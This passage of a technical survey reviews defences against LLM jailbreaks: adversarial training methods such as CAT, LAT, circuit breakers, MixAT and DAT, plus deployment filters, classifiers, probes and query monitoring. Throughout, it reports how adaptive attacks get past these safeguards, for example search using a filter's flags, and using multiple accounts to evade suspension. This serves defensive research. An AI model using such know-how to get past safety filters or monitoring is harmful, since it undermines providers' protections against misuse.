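Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over text by changing the tokens' embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small change δᵢ to the embedding of each token and improves it with the gradient:

δ ← δ + α sign(∇ log p(harmful reply | x + δ)),

where α is the step size. All the tokens can change at once, as pixels can in an image. Ten such steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and a weight update takes 3.2 seconds. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation.

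The model then learns from a loss that compares two replies:

L_adv = log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ).

Suppose that, under attack, the paint shop's chatbot says "The clear sky is blue" with probability 0.5 and refuses with probability 0.1. The loss is 1.61. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the loss falls to −4.50. Another term rewards normal answers to ordinary requests, because without it a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

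Almost none of the altered embeddings correspond to real words, so CAT trains a model on inputs that no user could type. CAT still helped against text attacks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to a CAT-trained version of the open-weight model Zephyr 7B, compared with 40% for R2D2. Fine-tuning another model the same way without the perturbations gave no extra robustness, so the perturbations must have made the difference. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only about four models.

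### Perturbing activations, and making that cheaper

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the same kind of change deeper inside the model. If H(x) stands for the activations in one layer, the objective is

min_θ E[ L(H(x), y) + λ max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ ε} L(H(x) + Δ, y) ],

where Δ is the change to the activations, ε limits its size and λ sets how much weight the attacked version gets.

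In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the inner search still takes most of the computation in LAT, about two thirds when it runs for eight steps. They therefore run the search on a smaller surrogate, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, and apply the resulting Δ to the full model. To choose which neurons to keep, they multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and add up the absolute values over a small dataset. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 contributes 0.5, so it is more worth keeping than one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, which contributes 0.2.

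This defence relies on transfer, and it depends on the surrogate's quality much as a transfer attack does. In a test on the small model Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time after training with the full model as its own surrogate, 33% when the surrogate had a quarter of its neurons removed, and 89% when it had half removed. When a quarter was removed at random, GCG succeeded 95% of the time.

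He, Lin and colleagues also train a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights. Together, the two changes reduced computation per training step by an average of 29.6% across three models, but by only 16% on the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. On that model, GCG's success rate was 2% with ordinary LAT and 15% with the modified version. The experiments used only classifiers, for tasks such as sorting film reviews and detecting spam, so they don't show whether the method would work for a chat model's refusals.

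### Redirecting harmful internal states

Circuit breakers do not search for attacks at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful reply, whatever prompt it received. They train the model to leave those states. If r₀ is the original model's activation on a harmful text and r is the new model's, the loss on that text is

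max(0, cos(r₀, r)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if r₀ is (3, 4) and r is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If r becomes (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The model then tends to produce gibberish instead of the harmful reply. A second loss, ‖r₀ − r‖, keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

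On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate across ten kinds of test from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the model's score on a standard conversation test. The tests included attacks on embeddings, which succeeded against the protected model on 9.6% of requests. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding test with a better-tuned attack and scored several replies per request. Their attack succeeded on 100% of requests, both on this model and on a Mistral model for which Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7%.

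An attacker needs the model's weights to change its embeddings, so this result does not describe the risk from users of a chat service. It does show that the original low success rates came from a weak attack. The embedding attack also succeeded on every request to three models without circuit breakers. Later tests by Hu and colleagues showed that the success of text attacks also depended on the method used. Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests to the Llama model with circuit breakers, while GCG succeeded on only 3%.

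### Mixing paraphrases with embedding changes

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine text attacks with CAT. Their method, also called MixAT, first rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The set of inputs it can train on is

{x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the plain requests. Paraphrases take little compute to produce because they need no search. Training Llama 3 8B this way took 1 hour 40 minutes on one GPU and cost about $8. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training raised this to almost 13 hours and about $64.

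The table shows success rates on 40 HarmBench requests to versions of Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of six attacks or the plain request succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Persuasive paraphrases | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
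| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% |

R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes and resisted them completely, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded against it on most requests. A developer who tested it only with GCG would have thought it nearly perfect. MixAT was trained on the same kind of paraphrase as the one in the table, so its 0% there was expected. Its resistance to PAIR is better evidence that its defence generalises.

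Training attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded against the trained model for 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they generated attacks during training.

### Why these defences fail against other prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite wording also made it comply with harmful requests. The training requests were nearly all blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands.

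Hu and colleagues explain such failures in general terms. A developer wants to minimise the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that people might naturally write, which they call the population robust risk. Training instead minimises the average over a fixed list of prompts, the empirical robust risk. The two can differ because training missed the worst change to a listed prompt, or because the list contains nothing like the prompt a user sends. CAT and LAT work on the first problem by searching the neighbourhood of each listed prompt, but neither adds prompts to the list.

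For the paint shop's chatbot, the list might hold direct questions about the colours of the sky, grass and snow. Perturbing their embeddings covers odd spellings and added suffixes, but not a prompt framed as an answer key to a weather quiz, which is too different from the questions on the list. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples a model finds hardest, while keeping the new distribution within a set distance of the original. With common measures of distance such as the KL divergence, the new distribution can only include prompts already on the list, so reweighting doesn't cover the quiz prompt either.

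### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues' own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), replaces the list with samples from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt that leads to a given reply. Its objective is

E_{y, x ~ p_diff(x | y)} [ max_δ L_adv(x + δ, y) ] + λ E_u [ KL(p₀(· | u) ‖ p(· | u)) ].

Here y is the opening of a harmful reply, p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, and L_adv is the loss from CAT. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the new model p close to the original model p₀ on ordinary conversations u. DAT therefore applies CAT to a wider range of starting prompts.

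To build the training set, Hu and colleagues:

1. took harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, each with an agreeing reply;
2. had LLaDA, the diffusion model used in the inpainting attack, write 1,000 prompts for each reply;
3. sent these to the model they wanted to protect and scored its answers with StrongREJECT;
4. kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts per request, or 1,600 in total.

The trained models were tested on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Inpainting and Best-of-N had about 1,000 attempts per request, and a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with a score for willingness to answer harmless requests in the last column.

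| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 0.672 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
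| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

DAT reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 36%, compared with 77% for the next best method. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5 14B, at 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. With 100 requests, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But StrongREJECT wrongly marks many harmless replies as harmful at this threshold, so all the rates are probably too high.

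The "diffusion prompts only" row shows a version of DAT without embedding perturbations. It resisted inpainting but not Best-of-N, whereas CAT did the reverse. Diffusion prompts and embedding perturbations evidently protect against different attacks.

DAT's lead comes entirely from the inpainting attack. On the other attacks in the table, it did about as well as MixAT, and slightly worse on GCG and PAIR. Inpainting is also the attack most like DAT's training data, because the same technique produced both, though for different requests. R2D2 had likewise looked strong against GCG because that attack resembled its training data. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with two simple ways of getting past a refusal, putting a request in the past tense and translating it into a less common language, but they tested neither. Testing them would help show whether DAT covers natural prompts in general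 or mainly the ones that LLaDA tends to generate.

### What the bound covers

Hu and colleagues also prove that a more accurate sampler gives a better estimate of the population risk. Let q(x | y) be the natural distribution of prompts before a harmful reply y. Suppose the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M, and the total variation distance between q(x | y) and p_diff(x | y) averages at most ε over harmful replies. Then

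|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_pop is the population robust risk and R_diff is the same risk with prompts from the diffusion model.

The proof uses the same inequality as SALSA's bound, applying it to each reply and then averaging over replies. The factor is 2M because the loss can range from −M to M.

Suppose that in natural text, 60% of the prompts that lead to "The clear sky is blue" are quizzes and 40% are poems, while the sampler writes 70% quizzes and 30% poems. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. If the loss is 1 on quizzes and −1 on poems, the true average is 0.2 and the sampler's is 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is exactly the limit for M = 1.

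The experiments do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers the sampler's full distribution and natural harmful replies, but training used 1,600 prompts for a fixed set of replies, so DAT too works from a finite list. The theorem also requires a limit on the loss. Clipping could impose one, but the logarithms in L_adv have no lower limit, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that CAT had used because the models became more robust without them.

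The filter matters most because it keeps only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts, so DAT trains on the top 1.6% of the sampler's output. The distance between that subset and the full distribution is 0.984, which is so large that the bound allows almost any difference in risk. The theorem supports training on all of an accurate sampler's output, but DAT uses a small and deliberately unrepresentative part of it.

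### How many prompts, and which ones

Experiments on Llama 3 8B give more direct support. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main results, even though both used 16 prompts. The models in this experiment scored only about 0.4 on XSTest, so they may have refused more often.

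They also trained one model on the best 16 of the 1,000 prompts for each request and another on the worst 16. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against the first and 61% against the second. Training on a single good prompt per request also worked better than training on 16 bad ones. More data alone therefore doesn't explain DAT's robustness, which also requires training on prompts that would have worked as attacks.

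The best and worst prompts came from the same sampler, so comparing them measures the value of selecting prompts that work on the target. Hu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that a sampler must capture natural harmful prompts faithfully. Training a model on 16 random samples would show how much the sampler contributes without this selection, which is the case the theorem describes.

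### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, so robustness is hard to interpret without measuring how often the model refuses safe requests. XSTest includes 250 safe requests that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The original Llama 3 8B answered 66% of them, and the DAT version answered 46.4%.

CAT had the same score on Llama, so DAT's greater robustness did not come with a lower score. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT scored 0.464, compared with 0.544 for CAT and 0.748 for the original model, though MixAT was lower still at 0.388. Circuit breakers scored 0.672 on Llama with no apparent drop, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their training data, so that score is weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless requests.

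This drawback barely shows up in tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama scored 0.638 before DAT and 0.639 after. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such tests usually leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's turn. A model can therefore answer exam questions in the test but refuse them in a chat.

Studies also disagree about how much MixAT with GCG lowers Llama 3 8B's XSTest score. Dékány and colleagues report a drop of about 50 points, from 98% to 47.6%. Hu and colleagues report a drop of about 20 points for the same original and trained models, from 66% to 45.6%. The scores after training nearly agree, so the studies must differ mainly in how they prompted the original model or scored its answers.

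Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and willingness to answer by changing λ and the number of steps in the inner search. At every level of willingness Hu and colleagues tested, DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT. When set to answer nearly as many XSTest requests as the original model, DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods.

### Attackers trained against the defence

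The attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests are all weaker than the ones that came a few months later. IHO, the diffusion attacker that learns from a target's replies, succeeded on every held-out request against circuit breakers, LAT and CAT at a threshold of 0.5. Limbach and colleagues found that at the stricter threshold of 0.8, IHO still succeeded on 45% of these requests against LAT and 53% against CAT, compared with 23% against each for inpainting.

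Limbach and colleagues did not include DAT among their targets, and no published study appears to have tested IHO or a similar trained attacker against it. Hu and colleagues have released their models, so the experiment would be easy to run. The outcome is hard to predict. IHO starts from LLaDA, the model whose prompts DAT learned to refuse, so its first attempts might earn too few high scores to learn from. But as IHO trains, it moves away from LLaDA's usual prompts and towards prompts the target still answers. An attacker trained on another robust model and then transferred to DAT would avoid the early shortage of high scores.

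*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a different defence with a method that would also suit DAT. It trains a new attacker from scratch against every combination of model and defence, using 15 requests, and tests the attacker on 85 others. The 36% figure for DAT is the share of requests that a handful of older attacks could break. No one has yet trained an attacker against DAT in this way, and such an attacker may break a much larger share.

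## Filters, detectors and query monitoring around deployed models, 2023 to 2026

Adversarial training changes the model, but a provider can also leave the model as it is and put checks around it. These checks can block a prompt before the model answers, stop a reply partway through, or close an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts.

### Two early defences against garbled suffixes

GCG's suffixes look like nothing a person would write, and the first filters, from 2023, relied on this. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is under an ordinary language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

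perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/10 given the ones before it, the prompt's perplexity is 10. Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request of this kind, and each suffix token has a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity rises to about 316. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 175.6, which would block this prompt. If the request had 60 ordinary tokens instead, the perplexity would be about 56 and the same suffix would pass, unless the filter also checked shorter stretches of text.

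Perplexity filters miss readable jailbreaks, such as those from PAIR and AdvPrompter, because the wording is probable. They can also block harmless requests that contain improbable text. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a perplexity filter wrongly blocked 12% of ordinary requests, compared with 2% for Llama Guard 2. Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter reduced the success of five attacks by only 19.2% on average.

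SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues also published in 2023, works because optimised suffixes are fragile. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and sends them all to the model. The user gets a refusal if the model refuses most copies.

Suppose a garbled suffix still works on 20% of the randomly changed copies that SmoothLLM makes. With five copies, the chance that at least three succeed, and so win the majority vote, is about 6%. A readable prompt is much more likely to still work after a few misspellings. If it works on 80% of changed copies, the vote raises its success rate to 94%. An attacker can also retry. If SmoothLLM draws new random changes each time, an attack with a 6% chance per attempt has a better than 90% chance of succeeding within 40 attempts.

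### Adapting the attack to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used three kinds of automated attack and a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All the attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the promising attempts. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

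Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were designed against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised protective text to every prompt. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. The attacker's score included the probabilities that the target gave to chosen harmful text, so the attacker had more information than a chat user would.

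The other ten defences target prompt injection, and four of them are separate filters. Nasr and colleagues tested the filters on an AI agent that handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The table compares a fixed attack text with a search adapted to each filter. The first column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adapted search |
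|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so a 0% success rate with a filter doesn't show that the filter works. The adapted search, however, succeeded 75% of the time without a filter. PIGuard reduced that rate, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

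The search received each filter's decision and its confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. MELON is a defence that runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Against MELON on a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76% of the time even without being told how the defence works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

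### How much effort these attacks took

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues object that such attacks need manual adaptation, immense computation and access to proprietary models. This fairly describes the preparation, since someone had to design a scoring method for each defence, and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its longest reasoning setting, to propose every revision.

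The search took a median of 13 to 110 queries to first succeed, depending on the combination of model and defence. These medians exclude cases in which it had not succeeded after 800 queries, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement learning attack needed more queries, with at least 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search on 29 scenarios. The humans succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by humans if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

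The results are also weaker evidence about filters for dangerous knowledge than about filters for prompt injection. An injected instruction to send an email can look like a normal office message, so a filter may have nothing suspicious to find. A reply that explains how to make a weapon must contain the explanation in some form, so a filter that checks replies has something to detect. Nasr and colleagues did not test a filter of this kind.

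### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such filters at Anthropic. They start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies for each category. The researchers then expand this set by translating and rewording the text and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model generate more attacks. They add harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much. Because the training data comes from the rules, the developer can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and retraining the classifiers.

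One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to a bug-bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No valid report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but it relied on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier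 had flagged a reply.

The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, which refused too many ordinary requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second system. In automated tests, the second system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

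### Checking the prompt and reply together

A classifier that checks only a chatbot's reply can miss meaning that depends on the prompt. If a customer sends a paint shop's chatbot a list of colours and it answers "the third one", only someone who has seen the list can tell which colour it means. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited this weakness and could also hide a request by scattering it through a longer text.

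These disguises often made the model's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attack that gets past a filter may therefore provide much less useful information than the unguarded model could, although the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

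Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier that evaluates the reply together with the prompt. This improved protection but used 50% more compute. They then reduced compute by running a lighter classifier on all traffic and a more accurate one only on the exchanges the first found suspicious. If the lighter classifier uses a third as much compute as the accurate one and passes on 10% of traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on everything.

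The final system makes the first check almost free by using the activations that the protected model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights W and adds a constant b:

z = W · ψ + b,

where ψ contains the activations from every layer at one token. A high score z suggests that the exchange is harmful. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

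Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in the training loss of

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions, the last gets more than 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can then rate the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a false alarm.

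When the probe's score is high, a second classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the second classifier's.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Running costs are relative to the older design.

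| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Running cost | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but there is weaker evidence that the final system is also more robust. If it were as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The new architecture also doesn't explain most of the fall in false refusals from 0.38% in 2025, because the older design's rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

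Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Bounty participants had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The hours that bounty participants spend without success may therefore be a poor guide to what a better-equipped attacker could do.

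### Outside tests in 2026

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks. According to the paper, it gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use, including classifier-based systems of a kind that had survived thousands of hours of red teaming. The only information it needs from each query is whether the classifier flagged the exchange, so hiding a filter's confidence scores is evidently not enough to stop automated search.

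Human experts can also still get past safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. The institute shares such findings with the companies so they can fix the weaknesses, which means a successful attack may soon stop working.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reports that models' capability scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes better resistance to developers' investment in safeguards.

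### Screening prompts with small draft models

A filter that checks only the prompt is fast, but it has to guess what the model will say. Cai and colleagues try to improve the guess by using the transfer of jailbreaks as a warning. Before the target receives a prompt, a small draft model writes b replies to it. Llama Guard 2 checks the prompt with each draft and returns ℓᵢ = 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The system blocks the prompt if

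(1/b) Σᵢ ℓᵢ > τ.

The draft models have only 125 or 135 million parameters, but their answers do not need to be good because users never see them. In the main tests, b was 20 and τ was 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a prompt.

The threshold matters because small models sometimes write something unsafe by accident. Suppose each draft for a harmless prompt independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe. Blocking on a single unsafe draft would reject this prompt 18% of the time, while requiring four would reject it about 1 time in 24,000. If a jailbreak makes each draft unsafe with 30% probability, the four-draft rule catches it about 89% of the time. If the probability is 10%, the rule catches it only 13% of the time.

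This helps explain why the defence works much better against some attacks than others. GCG's suffixes transferred to certain small models up to 88% of the time, while prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, mostly transferred less than 20% of the time. Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompt alone, the draft system with the 125-million-parameter model reduced missed attacks by 57% for GCG but by only 7.74% for AutoDAN. It wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone.

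The draft system usually took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack. Checking the target's reply only after it was complete took 8.8 seconds for one target and more than 334 seconds for another. The draft system's speed advantage would be smaller over a filter like Anthropic's, which can stop a reply at any token.

Cai and colleagues also describe how an attacker might adapt, by searching for a prompt x that minimises

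−log p_target(y | x) + λ log p_draft(y | x),

where y is a harmful reply. The first term favours prompts that work on the target, and the second penalises those that also work on the draft model. They argue that differences between the two models' vocabularies would make the search difficult, but they did not try it. An attacker model that writes whole sentences doesn't need a shared vocabulary. Some prompts might also pass simply because a model with 125 million parameters can't follow them.

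### Combining defences

Combining filters stops more attacks only if the filters miss different ones. Luo and Han tested this in *CASCADE*, their comparison of 19 attacks and 15 defences. They grouped the defences into those that check the prompt, those that change the prompt and those that check the reply. The table shows the average reduction in the success of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the change in answer quality on ordinary requests to three other models.

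| Defence | What it does | Change in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Checks the prompt | −54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | Checks the prompt | −79.9% | −9.6% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard | Check the prompt | −86.7% | −9.6% |
| Safety reminder | Changes the prompt | −18.1% | −6.7% |
| Llama Guard | Checks the reply | −67.0% | −4.1% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | Check the reply | −83.7% | −7.4% |

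Combining prompt and reply checks gave the best overall protection. Checking prompts with PromptGuard and a 20-billion-parameter guard model reduced attack success by 82.3%. Adding Llama Guard and WildGuard to check replies raised the reduction to 94.6%. If the two stages made independent mistakes, about 2.9% of the original success (17.7% × 16.3%) would remain, but 5.4% did. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks, but it suggests that some jailbreaks get past several guards for the same reason.

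The strongest recommended combination also included a safety reminder and a third guard that checked replies. It reduced attack success by 97.4% and added 2.16 seconds to the average response time. An alternative that used only PromptGuard and WildGuard, both on prompts, added no measurable delay.

Luo and Han then tried their recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new requests. Attack success fell by 85% to 100%. The combinations that also checked replies wrongly rejected 7% to 8% of XSTest's safe but suspicious-looking requests, while PromptGuard and WildGuard rejected 1.2%. Without these defences, neither model rejected any of these requests.

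These tests cover single prompts, not longer conversations. More importantly, Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they worked well on undefended models, and did not adapt them to the filters. Tests of this kind made the defences examined by Nasr and colleagues look strong. The figures are useful for choosing between filters but could greatly overestimate protection against an attacker who studies the chosen combination.

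### Making repeated queries more expensive

All these filters assess one exchange at a time, but most black-box attacks involve a long series of exchanges. A provider can make such a series less informative to the attacker, slow it down or interrupt it.

A provider can make its service less informative to attackers by withholding token probabilities. The attack by Hayase and colleagues needed the exact values, and OpenAI's change to its interface stopped it. AISI's attack, however, needs only a filter's decision. A provider could hide that decision by making a blocked reply look like an ordinary refusal, but users with harmless requests would then find it harder to understand what went wrong.

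Rate limits mainly affect the attacks that use the most queries. If a service allowed 50 prompts an hour, an attacker would need 200 hours to send the 10,000 versions of one request that Best-of-N can use. TAP, which averaged 16.2 queries per request on GPT-4o, would usually finish within the first hour.

The provider can also look for patterns across an account's prompts. Best-of-N sends many near-copies of the same request, and a token-by-token search sends strings that differ in only a few places. Comparing each new prompt with recent ones could expose both attacks, even if every prompt looks harmless alone. Attacker models that produce varied prompts would be harder to detect this way. An attack that learns from a filter's flags has a different weakness, because it must trigger some of them.

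Suspending accounts turns these signals into a limit on the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability a and triggers a flag with probability f, never both, and that the provider closes the account after k flags. The chance of a success before the account closes is

1 − (f / (a + f))^k.

With a = 0.02, f = 0.5 and k = 5, this is about 18%. Without suspensions, the same attacker would have an 87% chance of success within 100 attempts. But an attacker with ten accounts can be flagged 50 times, instead of five, before losing all access, which raises the chance to 86%. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts and on whether the provider can link accounts belonging to the same person.

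A filter with few false alarms makes suspension fairer to ordinary users. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting five flags, if false alarms are spread evenly. In practice, some users probably get more false alarms than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would be at greater risk of suspension than most users.

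None of these measures can stop an attacker from preparing a prompt on another model. If that prompt succeeds half the time and triggers a flag 10% of the time, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding before being flagged, even if the provider closes accounts after one flag. Universal jailbreaks make the problem worse because one person can find the jailbreak and many others can use it, each with an unflagged account and a few queries.

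Some prepared attacks are less efficient. The transferred IHO attacker that got past GLM-5.3-Flash's filter still had up to 128 attempts per request, so monitoring could catch such an attacker when it sends its prompts.

Account suspensions can also stop researchers from measuring a model's safety. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary tests, even though they had a research access grant for red teaming. For similar reasons, they chose to test GLM-5.3-Flash instead of Anthropic's models. Luo and Han point out that a provider may also apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, so the same attack could get different results depending on the account's history. Without an agreement that fixes the safeguards during a test, outside researchers can't easily tell whether a low attack success rate is due to the model's robustness or to restrictions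 the provider has placed on their account.
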